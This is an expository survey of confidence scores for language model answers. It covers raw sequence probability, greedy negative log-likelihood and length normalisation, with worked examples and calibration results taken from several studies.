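A few-shot prompt places some solved examples before the question. If their answers are single words, the model will usually answer in a single word too. In the invented figures below, the total probability of Canberra stays at 0.70 and only the style of the reply changes.

| Prompt | Most probable string | Probability of that string |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with one-word answers | Canberra | 0.70 |
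| No examples | Canberra | 0.45 |
| Request for a full sentence | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.35 |

In the last row, the other 0.35 goes to sentences such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Answers naming Canberra have the same total probability in all three rows, but the raw confidence in the last row is half that in the first.

Cole and colleagues measured how answer format affects PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. They used Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, and kept only the questions that human raters had found unambiguous. The examples in the prompt showed either a short answer alone or a short answer with a longer explanation.

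| Format of the examples | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.843 |
| Short, then long (random examples) | 49.6% | 0.154 | 0.835 |
| Short, then long (handwritten examples) | 48.7% | 0.196 | 0.844 |
| Long, then short (random examples) | 42.5% | 0.420 | 0.656 |
| Long, then short (handwritten examples) | 50.5% | 0.474 | 0.756 |

When the long answer came first, the ECE was almost as large as the accuracy. This would happen if nearly all the confidences were close to zero, presumably because the score included the dozens of tokens in the explanation. When the short answer came first, the ECE stayed low, so the score almost certainly did not include the explanation. Cole and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of prompt mattered little fits most of their accuracy figures and their scores based on repeated sampling, but not the raw probability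 results.

The number of examples matters too, although the evidence comes from a related score, length-normalised probability. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested this score with a version of GPT-3 on Natural Questions. The ECE was 0.117 with two examples, 0.134 with four, 0.244 with eight, 0.189 with 16 and 0.134 with 64, while accuracy rose steadily from 37.0% to 42.8%. Since the ECE shows no trend, the particular examples may matter as much as their number. The dataset they come from seems to matter less. On TriviaQA, examples from Natural Questions gave an ECE of 0.016, and examples from TriviaQA itself gave 0.038.

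The expected calibration error (ECE) of raw probability depends on both the model and the prompt. A threshold such as "trust answers above 0.5" may stop working when someone rewrites the instructions, even if the answers stay the same.

### The zero-one argument

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) makes the most developed case for the raw score, deriving it from scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability distribution once the outcome is known, and $S(p, y')$ is the penalty for distribution $p$ when the string $y'$ occurs. A rule is proper if the true distribution has the lowest possible expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other distribution does equally well.

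The derivation compares the model at hand, with parameters $w$, to an unknown true model. Other parameter settings $\tilde w$ stand in for the true one, each weighted by how plausible the training data $D$ make it. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, one draws a string from the model at hand, scores it against $\tilde w$ and averages over both:

$$\text{total uncertainty} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w \mid D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_w}\bigl[S(p_{\tilde w}, y')\bigr]$$

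Adding and subtracting the penalty of the model under its own distribution splits this total into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_w}\bigl[S(p_w, y')\bigr] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w \mid D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_w}\bigl[S(p_{\tilde w}, y') - S(p_w, y')\bigr]$$

The left term measures how much the model's outputs vary. The right term measures how much the predictions of other plausible models differ from the model's, so it reflects uncertainty that the training data don't resolve.

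The result depends on the scoring rule. Most earlier work used the logarithmic score, $-\log p(y')$, which makes the left-hand term the entropy of the model's outputs. Entropy involves every possible string, so one has to estimate it from samples. Aichberger and colleagues instead use the zero-one score, which gives a penalty of 0 if $y'$ is the most probable string under $p$ and 1 otherwise.

Let $y^*$ be the model's own most probable string. The model draws $y^*$ with probability $p_w(y^*)$ and pays nothing, and in all other cases it pays 1. The left-hand term is therefore

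$$p_w(y^*) \cdot 0 + \bigl(1 - p_w(y^*)\bigr) \cdot 1 = 1 - p_w(y^*)$$

For the Canberra question this is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, the chance that a new sample differs from the bare word "Canberra".

The same step turns the right-hand term into $p_w(y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w \mid D}[p_w(\tilde y^*)]$, where $\tilde y^*$ is the most likely string under another model. Suppose that the most likely string is "Canberra" for 80% of the plausible models, by weight, and "Sydney" for the other 20%. The term is then 0.45 − (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.04, and the total uncertainty is 0.59. Nobody can compute this average over all parameter settings of a model with billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues follow earlier work and drop the term.

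Two simplifications remain. They replace $1 - p_w(y^*)$ with $-\log p_w(y^*)$, which is numerically more stable and puts answers in the same order. And since no one can search all strings for $y^*$, they take the greedy answer:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The name stands for greedy negative log-likelihood. For "Canberra" the score is 0.51 + 0.29 = 0.80, which corresponds to a raw probability of e^−0.80 ≈ 0.45. When greedy decoding misses the most probable string, the score overstates the uncertainty.

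The derivation gives a reason to treat the top string's probability as a measure of how settled the model's output is, but it does not connect that probability to the truth. It drops the term for missing knowledge, and Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on consistent but inaccurate text can be wrong with low uncertainty. The zero-one score is also not strictly proper, because the penalty depends only on which string ranks first. If "Canberra" is the most frequent answer, two models that rank it first with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45 have the same expected penalty. The logarithmic loss used in training does penalise probabilities of the wrong size. The derivation therefore supports using raw probability to rank answers but gives no reason to expect calibration.

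Their other argument is practical. To come within $\epsilon$ of the top log-probability with a failure risk of at most $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon} \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples from the model, where $P_\epsilon$ is the total probability of all strings whose log-probability lies within $\epsilon$ of the best. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, only "Canberra" qualifies in the example, and seven samples are enough. The corresponding bound for entropy is $\frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities. If these are −10 and 0, the bound asks for 738 samples. Both bounds are cautious, and fewer samples may do, but the difference helps explain why entropy estimates from ten samples are rough. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, greedy decoding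 alone usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates still varied considerably after several samples.

### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested the score on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (an open-answer version of Natural Questions) and SVAMP, which contains elementary maths problems. The models answered each question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

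Each model's greedy answer was graded. Short phrases were graded both by word overlap with the reference answer and by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and sentences were graded by Llama only. Six models with these three combinations of style and grader make 18 settings, each averaged over the three question sets. The five rival methods all estimate some form of entropy from ten samples, three of them after grouping the samples by meaning. Their sampling temperature was tuned on separate questions, whereas G-NLL has nothing to tune.

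G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the next-best method and 0.677 for plain entropy. It came first in 13 of the 18 settings, although its lead was statistically significant in only five of those. Three of the five settings where it did not come first used the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the model in the test most like a large commercial chatbot. The other two used Falcon Mamba on full sentences.

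The next table gives the AUROC under the Llama grader, so that phrases and sentences are comparable. "Best rival" is the highest AUROC among the five sampling methods in each setting.

| Model | Phrase, G-NLL | Phrase, best rival | Sentence, G-NLL | Sentence, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.726 | 0.719 | 0.649 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
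| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.723 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.699 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, base | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.612 | 0.624 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.629 |

The methods are nearly tied on short phrases, given standard errors of 0.011 to 0.024. A single greedy answer therefore does about as well as ten samples with a fraction of the computation, though the evidence that it does better is weaker. All methods get much worse on full sentences. For the 8-billion-parameter base model, G-NLL falls from 0.726 to 0.649, and the best alternative falls further, from 0.719 to 0.600. The drop is therefore not specific to raw probability, although a sentence does allow more ways to phrase the same fact.

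The effect of answer length varies by question set, which the averages don't show. With the same base model and grader, G-NLL fell from 0.722 to 0.704 on TriviaQA when the answers were sentences instead of short phrases, but from 0.683 to 0.573 on NQ-Open, which is not far above guessing. Scores also depend on the grader. On short phrases, this model's average was 0.824 under word overlap and 0.726 under the Llama grader.

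An appendix compares G-NLL with a version divided by the number of tokens. The undivided score was better in all 18 settings, by at most 0.015 on short phrases and by 0.023 to 0.120 on sentences. For the 8-billion-parameter base model, dividing by length lowered the AUROC on sentences from 0.649 to 0.532. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that most tokens in a sentence are nearly certain, so averaging reduces the effect of the few improbable tokens that signal an error.

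They also varied how they found the string. On TriviaQA, the probability of a randomly sampled answer was a clearly worse signal than the probability of the greedy answer, and beam search was slightly better than greedy decoding. When they used five-beam search to produce the answers on all three sets, the average AUROC was 0.709, against 0.700 for the best rival. This is lower than the 0.721 for greedy answers, but the answers being judged had changed too, so this isn't evidence that a better search harms the score.

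Filtering answers by G-NLL improves accuracy only slightly over sampling-based methods. When the 20% most uncertain answers were discarded, average accuracy on the rest was 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best competing method. Aichberger and colleagues did not measure calibration, and neither AUROC nor this filtering test can measure it, since both depend only on the order of the scores.

### Different questions and different answers

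An AUROC over a question set compares answers to different questions. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that sequence probability is much less useful for choosing among several answers to the same question. They tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 models with up to about 8 billion parameters on six sets of tasks, none of which was short free-form trivia, and allowed up to 3,072 tokens per reply. Three of the sets (GPQA, MMLU and MedQA) are multiple-choice tests on which the model reasons before it picks a letter, and the others cover mathematics, programming and following instructions.

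Across the questions in a set, more probable replies were usually correct more often. The relation was strongest on the mathematics set, MATH500, and weaker but mostly positive on the fixed-choice tests and programming. For base models it was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions about its form. Zenn and Geiping sorted the replies into ten equally large bins by log-probability and correlated the bins' average log-probability with their accuracy. On MATH500 the correlation was nearly perfect for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. But averaging within bins removes most of the scatter, so this correlation is weak evidence of how well the probability predicts whether a single reply is correct.

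The correlation between sequence probability and correctness was also stronger where models were more accurate. Across all combinations of model, task set and decoding method, the strength of this correlation itself correlated with accuracy, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for models with further training. This suggests that sequence probability is least informative on tasks the model does badly, where a warning would be most useful.

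To compare answers to the same question, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 replies per question at a low temperature and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness among each question's replies. The correlations were spread evenly around zero and averaged about zero on every dataset except MATH500, where the average was positive. They tended to be higher for questions the model mostly got right, but varied widely. Consistent with the near-zero averages, a simple majority vote among the replies usually beat a vote that gave more probable replies more weight. Adjusting the decoding method to find more probable replies did not reliably improve accuracy either.

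The Canberra example shows how both results can be true. The wrong answer "Sydney" has a probability of 0.25, while the correct replies "Canberra, Australia" and "It is Canberra" have 0.15 and 0.10. Much of the difference in probability between answers to the same question comes from wording and length, while differences across questions also reflect how hard each question is for the model. Wording accounts for far more of the variation in a long chain of reasoning than in a one-word answer, so the near-zero correlations may not carry over to short answers in a fixed style. Until someone tests that, raw probability is safer for deciding which questions to check than for choosing among several answers to the same question.

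### Measured calibration

Some early figures that appear to measure raw sequence probability actually measure the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Si and colleagues reported an ECE for GPT-3 of 0.189 on Natural Questions, 0.038 on TriviaQA and 0.250 on HotpotQA, whose questions require two or more steps. They described these as results for "raw confidence scores", meaning geometric means that had not been rescaled afterwards. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, also used the geometric mean to compare seven open models. For an answer of several tokens, the geometric mean can be far higher than the raw product of the token probabilities.

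Cole and colleagues used the raw product of token probabilities. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) over ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference. In the table below, AmbigQA consists of questions that raters found ambiguous. For these, they prompted the model to write an interpretation of the question before the answer. Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

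| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | Natural Questions | 16.0% | 0.038 | 0.829 |
| PaLM 62B | Natural Questions | 38.8% | 0.111 | 0.823 |
| PaLM 540B | Natural Questions | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.843 |
| PaLM 540B | TriviaQA | 72.5% | 0.205 | 0.826 |
| PaLM 540B | AmbigQA | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.731 |
| Flan-PaLM | Natural Questions | 65.8% | 0.098 | 0.833 |
| Flan-PaLM | AmbigQA | 57.6% | 0.356 | 0.698 |

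The raw probability ranked answers to clear questions well, with an AUROC always above 0.82, but its values were off by 10 to 20 percentage points for all but the smallest model. Counting how many of ten samples matched the greedy answer gave a lower ECE for the largest PaLM, at 0.103 on Natural Questions and 0.052 on TriviaQA. The two methods were nearly equal for choosing which questions to answer. At a required accuracy of 80%, the model could answer 87.6% of TriviaQA with the raw probability and 88.1% with the count.

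The smallest model had the lowest ECE, which again shows that a low ECE can mean little. The model was usually wrong and usually gave its answers a low probability, so its average probability matched its accuracy. At a required accuracy of 80%, it could answer only 0.8% of the questions.

On ambiguous questions, the raw probability was too low. Cole and colleagues graded the same answers under two rules, one accepting the answer to any interpretation and a stricter one accepting only the answer to the closest interpretation. On AmbigQA, the stricter rule lowered accuracy from 0.448 to 0.419 and ECE from 0.316 to 0.287, a drop of 0.029 in both. On their two other sets of underspecified questions, the drops in accuracy and ECE also matched to within 0.001. Because the confidences were the same under both rules, ECE could fall as much as accuracy only if accuracy was above confidence in practically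 every bin. Subtracting ECE from accuracy then gives an average confidence of about 0.13. The written-out interpretation probably explains much of this low confidence, since it adds tokens to the product, a complication that Cole and colleagues mention.

Underconfidence may also explain the results on clear questions. ECE rose along with accuracy from the smallest PaLM to the largest, as one would expect if accuracy increased faster than the probability of any one string. This evidence is only suggestive, because the direction of the error can't be determined from the averages alone. Instruction tuning had mixed effects. Cole and colleagues write that it made the raw probability worse, but ECE on Natural Questions improved from 0.141 to 0.098, and ECE and AUROC both clearly worsened only on AmbigQA.

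Newer chat models appear to err in the opposite direction. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested the sequence probability of 12 instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of open questions, with another language model as grader. Across these models and question sets, the ECE of the raw probability fell as accuracy rose, the reverse of the pattern in PaLM. ECE would fall this way if the probability stayed high whether or not the model knew the answer, and Xia and colleagues describe such probabilities as tending towards overconfidence. Further training may cause this by leading chat models to put most of their probability on a single wording. A prompt that fixes the style of the answer also raises the probability of the top string, as when it rose from 0.45 to 0.70 for "Canberra". This improves calibration when confidence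 is too low but worsens it when confidence is too high.

Xia and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ to graded answers and replaces the probability $p$ with $1/(1+e^{-(ap+b)})$. This improved the calibration of the raw probability, but the ECE still varied with the model's accuracy. A correction fitted on easy questions may therefore fail on hard ones.

Work from 2026 adds little about the unadjusted score on trivia questions. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports ECE for mathematical questions, where scores over the whole reply were better calibrated than scores over the final answer alone for every model and question set. But those replies contain long reasoning, and the scores are averages over tokens, not raw products. *TRACE* (2026) includes the total log-probability of the answer among its 19 simple baselines. It uses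 the unadjusted scores for AUROC, but for the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, it first converts them into probabilities using separate graded answers. A good Brier score in such a test depends on both the raw probability and the conversion, so it may not carry over to someone who has no graded answers and must use the raw probability alone.

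## Dividing by length

A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which is greater than 1, so adding a token can never raise it. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, an answer of two tokens has a sequence probability of 0.81, one of five tokens 0.59 and one of ten tokens 0.35. The ten-token answer looks the least reliable if these numbers are used as confidence scores, even though every token in all three answers had the same probability.

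The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the length-normalised probability is

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

The name "dividing by length" comes from the right-hand side, where the log probability is divided by $n$. All three answers above now score 0.9. In the Canberra example, the bare answer is one word plus the end token, so its score is the square root of 0.45, or 0.67. The next table gives the scores of all five named answers, with and without the end token.

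| Complete answer | Sequence probability | Tokens, with end | Normalised, with end | Normalised, without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Canberra, Australia | 0.15 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| It is Canberra | 0.10 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| It is Sydney | 0.025 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Total | 0.975 | | 2.66 | 1.99 |

The sequence probabilities add up to 0.975, which leaves 0.025 for all other strings. The normalised scores add up to 2.66. They can't be the probabilities of the five replies, because a single reply can be only one of these strings and so the probabilities can't total more than 1. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *MARS* that length-normalised scores do not form a probability distribution, and they give a version that divides each score by the total over all possible sequences. For a real model that total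 is probably infinite. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and if these probabilities never fall below some small positive number, no string's geometric mean does either, so adding the scores of infinitely many strings gives an infinite total.

The raw score of 0.45 predicts how often the model will write "Canberra" and stop, but the normalised score of 0.67 doesn't predict how often the model will do anything. A score can still be calibrated without being a probability under the model, but only experiments can show whether answers with a normalised score of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

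### From translation to confidence

Dividing by length comes from machine translation, where it addressed a different problem, a bias toward short sentences. A translation system searches for the most probable sentence, and a better search tends to find shorter ones because their probabilities are products of fewer factors. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes the average log-probability per word as a heuristic but widely used remedy. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) traces the idea of dividing by length to earlier work on audio chords.

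In their experiments with a Russian–English system, widening the beam search from 10 partial translations to 1,000 shrank the output from 90% of the correct length to 31%. The score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and more than a third of the translations were empty. In one example, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, which is a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The correct translation's log-probability falls below that by the third token, so an exhaustive search would choose the empty translation. Dividing by length kept BLEU at 25.3 even with the widest beam.

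Murray and Chiang compare three corrections, where $s$ is the log-probability and $m$ the number of tokens:

- plain division, $s/m$;
- the formula of Google's translation system, $s \cdot 6^\alpha/(5+m)^\alpha$, in which the exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength;
- a fixed reward for each word, $s + \gamma m$.

They preferred the word reward, which did slightly better on most measures and, unlike plain division, can be tuned on example translations. They also found it strange to change a model by dividing by length without a matching change in its training. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), the study behind the empty translations mentioned earlier, found that with plain division, exact search produced translations of about the right length but of lower quality than those from ordinary beam search. The study concludes that normalisation does not fix the underlying fault in the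 model's probabilities.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, carried the division over from choosing an output to measuring how uncertain it is. They worked on translation and speech recognition. Their reason was that distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so they divided each uncertainty measure by length to obtain a rate, in the sense of so much uncertainty per token. Their estimate from $S$ sampled outputs is

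$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L^{(s)}} \ln p(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

where $L^{(s)}$ is the length of the sample $y^{(s)}$. With a single output, this is minus the logarithm of the length-normalised probability. Bakman and colleagues describe how later work on question answering took over the normalised score and used it in place of the sequence probability.

Dividing by length served a different purpose in machine translation. A translation system compares candidates for the same source sentence, and the correction keeps its search from returning outputs that are too short or even empty. A confidence score has to be comparable across different questions, and its size matters as well as how it ranks answers. A correction that works for translation may not meet either requirement.

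### How predictable tokens raise the score

Dividing the log-probability by length can make a less probable answer look much safer than a more probable one, only because its spelling is predictable. For example, suppose a model answers two different questions, and the end token is left out. One answer is a single token with probability 0.5, so its score is 0.5. The other is a four-token name whose first token has probability 0.4 and whose remaining tokens are certain once the first is written. Its sequence probability is 0.4, but its normalised score is the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.80.

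Certain tokens add nothing to the evidence for an answer, but each of them pulls the average towards 1. If only one token is in doubt, with probability $p$, the score of an $n$-token answer is $p^{1/n}$:

| Tokens in the answer | Score if $p$ = 0.1 | Score if $p$ = 0.4 | Score if $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
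| 16 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If the doubtful token's probability is well calibrated, the answers in the middle column are right 40% of the time. The normalised score is then overconfident by 40 percentage points at four tokens and by 54 at sixteen. The scores also bunch together near the top of the range, so a threshold can do little to separate them. Google's milder formula would distort the scores of short answers less. With $\alpha$ = 1, it divides the log-probability of a four-token answer by 1.5 instead of 4. The name then scores 0.54, still slightly above the more probable one-token answer.

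Full sentences make this worse. Bakman and colleagues use the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the reply "Mars is known as the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers the question, and the other words mostly repeat the question. The geometric mean still gives every token the same weight. If "Mars" had a probability of 0.4 and the six other words were certain, the reply would score 0.88.

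The same pattern appeared in translation. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) cites a 2019 study by Cohen and Beck, which found that wide beam searches often returned an unlikely beginning followed by an almost certain continuation, and that these translations were worse. Raw probability has a related weakness, which Murray and Chiang illustrate with an imagined word-by-word system that translates the French *un hélicoptère*. After "a" it can continue with "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", and after "an" only with "autogyro". If "a" has probability 0.6, split evenly among its continuations, and "an" has 0.4, then "an autogyro" is the most probable translation at 0.4, compared with 0.2 for each of the others. All four translations have two words, so dividing by length doesn't change their order.

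One serious doubt and several slight ones can also produce the same geometric mean. Token probabilities of 0.4, 1, 1 and 1 give the same score as four tokens at about 0.8 each. In a four-digit year, each slight doubt may be a separate chance of error, and the raw product of 0.4 is then the better estimate. In a sentence, the doubts may concern only the phrasing, and 0.8 may be closer. Both formulas depend only on the product and the number of tokens, so they can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

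### What counts as a token

The exponent $1/n$ makes the score depend on how the tokeniser splits words. Suppose another model has exactly the same distribution over complete answers but splits "Canberra" into three tokens, the second and third with probability 1. The sequence probability of the bare answer is still 0.45, but the answer now has four tokens instead of two, counting the end token, so its normalised score rises from 0.67 to 0.82. Likewise, if the comma in "Canberra, Australia" were a separate token, that answer would score 0.62 instead of 0.53, and the total in the table above would be 2.75. A threshold set on one model's normalised scores therefore may not suit a model with a different vocabulary, even if the two are equally accurate and equally uncertain.

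Counting the end token changes the normalised score even when the model is certain to stop. The raw probability of "Sydney" is 0.25 either way, but its normalised score is 0.25 without the end token and 0.50 with it. In general, a one-token answer with probability $p$ followed by a certain stop scores $p$ if the end token is excluded and $\sqrt{p}$ if it is counted.

Byte-pair encoding generally keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so obscure names tend to have more tokens than famous ones. Models also plausibly know least about obscure people and places. If so, normalisation raises scores most for rare names, where the model is most likely to be wrong. None of the studies discussed here tests this on short factual answers.

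### When length carries information

A reasonable argument for normalising is that it can offset part of the penalty that raw probability puts on an unusual wording. In the Canberra table, "It is Canberra" has a lower sequence probability than the wrong answer "Sydney" (0.10 against 0.25), mainly because the model rarely begins with "It", but it has a higher normalised score (0.56 against 0.50). Normalising also keeps the numbers in a usable range for long replies, whose sequence probabilities are practically zero. And since the geometric mean is never below the product, normalising can help where raw probability is too low.

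The arguments against dividing by length are the dilution and tokeniser effects above, and that length can itself be a sign of error. If longer answers are more often wrong, a score that falls with length helps identify wrong answers, if only by accident. But longer answers can also be more often right, and some graders favour short answers whether or not they are better. How much of the length effect to remove therefore depends on the task.

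In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured these effects for three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on eight translation sets, the one-sentence news summaries of XSum, and the multi-step primary-school maths problems of GSM8K. They fitted a straight line to uncertainty as a function of output length, using up to 2,000 examples from each set. The raw measure of uncertainty was $-\log p(y \mid x)$, and the per-token measure divided this by the number of tokens. They fitted similar lines to output quality. The slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, with lengths and scores on normalised scales, were as follows.

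| Task | Raw uncertainty | Per-token uncertainty | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (2014 set) | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.027 |
| Summaries | +0.142 | −0.261 | +0.062 |
| Maths problems | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.277 |

Raw scores indicated less confidence as outputs got longer, while per-token scores indicated more. Both trends appeared in all three models, though for two of them the per-token trend on Finnish–English translation was too weak to distinguish from chance. Dividing by length left a slight trend in the opposite direction on translation, but on summaries the reversed trend was steeper than the original.

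A simple model explains the overshoot. Suppose a typical output of $L$ tokens has a raw uncertainty of $a + bL$, where $a$ is a fixed amount of doubt, for instance about how to begin. Dividing by length gives $b + a/L$, which falls as $L$ grows. Division removes the trend completely only if $a$ is zero, that is, if raw uncertainty is proportional to length.

The last column of the table shows whether the trends were misleading. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so neither score should have changed with it. On the maths problems, longer solutions were clearly less accurate, presumably because harder problems need more steps. The raw score correctly fell with length, but the per-token score rose. On summaries, quality rose a little with length, and the per-token score rose too, but too steeply.

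### Subtracting the trend

Vashurin and colleagues then replaced division with a correction fitted to data. It works in three steps, with a fourth for tasks where quality depends on length:

1. Collect a set of outputs from the model and record the uncertainty $u(y)$ and the length $|y|$ of each.
2. Fit the straight line $\hat u(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta$, which gives the uncertainty that is typical for an output of that length.
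3. For a new output, subtract the typical value, so that the corrected score is $u(y) - \hat u(y)$.
4. If quality depends on length, fit a second line $\hat q(y) = \delta|y| + \gamma$ to graded outputs and subtract it too. Where longer outputs are worse, this makes them more uncertain again.

In an invented example, the typical uncertainty of an answer with $|y|$ tokens is $0.3 + 0.25|y|$. A two-token answer with probability 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.80, which is typical for its length, so its corrected score is 0. An eight-token answer with probability 0.135 has an uncertainty of 2.0 against a typical 2.3, so its corrected score is −0.3. The eight-token answer counts as safer because it is unusually probable for its length. Plain division would also favour it, but would favour even a typical eight-token answer, whose geometric-mean token probability is 0.75, against 0.67 for the two-token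 answer.

The study used the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well each score picks out bad outputs. This ratio compares the gain in average quality from discarding the most uncertain outputs first with the gain from discarding the worst outputs first. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The next table again covers Llama 3.1 8B, with translation quality measured by COMET, a trained grading model.

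| Task | Raw | Raw, corrected | Per token | Per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English (2014 set) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Russian–English (2014 set) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Finnish–English (2019 set) | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Maths problems | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Without correction, neither score is consistently better, even within translation. The correction usually helps, but on the 2019 Russian–English set it lowered the raw score's ratio from 0.43 to 0.41. On the maths problems, the average gain over two models was 0.09 for the per-token score and zero for the raw score, which is expected if the raw score's trend was already roughly right. Quadratic and cubic curves were not consistently better than a straight line.

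The study included no short factual answers, and it chose its tasks because their outputs naturally vary in length. Answers of one to five tokens leave less of a trend to fit. The line would also need refitting whenever the model or the prompt changed. The corrected score can rank answers, but it can be negative, so using it as a probability requires a further conversion fitted on graded answers.

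### Comparisons on short answers

If all the answers in a set have the same number of tokens, raw and normalised scores rank them identically and have the same AUROC. Differences in ranking should therefore be small for short answers, and published comparisons mostly find that they are. For example, Aichberger and colleagues found that the raw score did only slightly better on short phrases.

*UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and length-normalised probability on short answers to questions about images. Its uncertainty measure combines how much several sampled answers differ in meaning with the average of $1-p$ over the samples, where $p$ is each sample's probability. Length-normalising $p$ had little effect on the combined measure.

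| Question set | AUROC, raw | AUROC, normalised | ECE, raw | ECE, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.038 | 0.062 |
| AdVQA | 0.787 | 0.779 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| OKVQA | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| MathVista | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.067 | 0.068 |

Both versions used the same meaning-based part, which would mask some of the difference, and the ECE is for the combined measure after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The table is therefore weak evidence about either probability on its own. Lau and colleagues still recommend raw probability for short answers, for a theoretical reason. The average of $1-p$ over samples estimates the chance that two independent samples are different strings, which is about 0.70 in the Canberra example. With normalised scores, the average does not estimate the chance of any event. For long replies,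 they recommend the normalised score or a score for the final answer alone.

The differences are much larger when a model scores listed options. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) showed five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a question with its options and scored each option by either the sum or the average of its tokens' log-probabilities. For both methods, Phalod converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, took the option with the largest share as the answer and used that share as the confidence. With sums, this share is the candidate-normalised probability defined earlier. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

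| Model and question set | AUROC, summed | AUROC, averaged | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC | 0.693 | 0.557 | 0.216 | 0.119 |
| Phi-2, ARC | 0.693 | 0.547 | 0.131 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC | 0.533 | 0.511 | 0.576 | 0.383 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, ARC | 0.537 | 0.484 | 0.336 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.742 | 0.593 | 0.252 | 0.123 |
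| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.634 | 0.611 | 0.351 | 0.075 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.590 | 0.237 | 0.109 |
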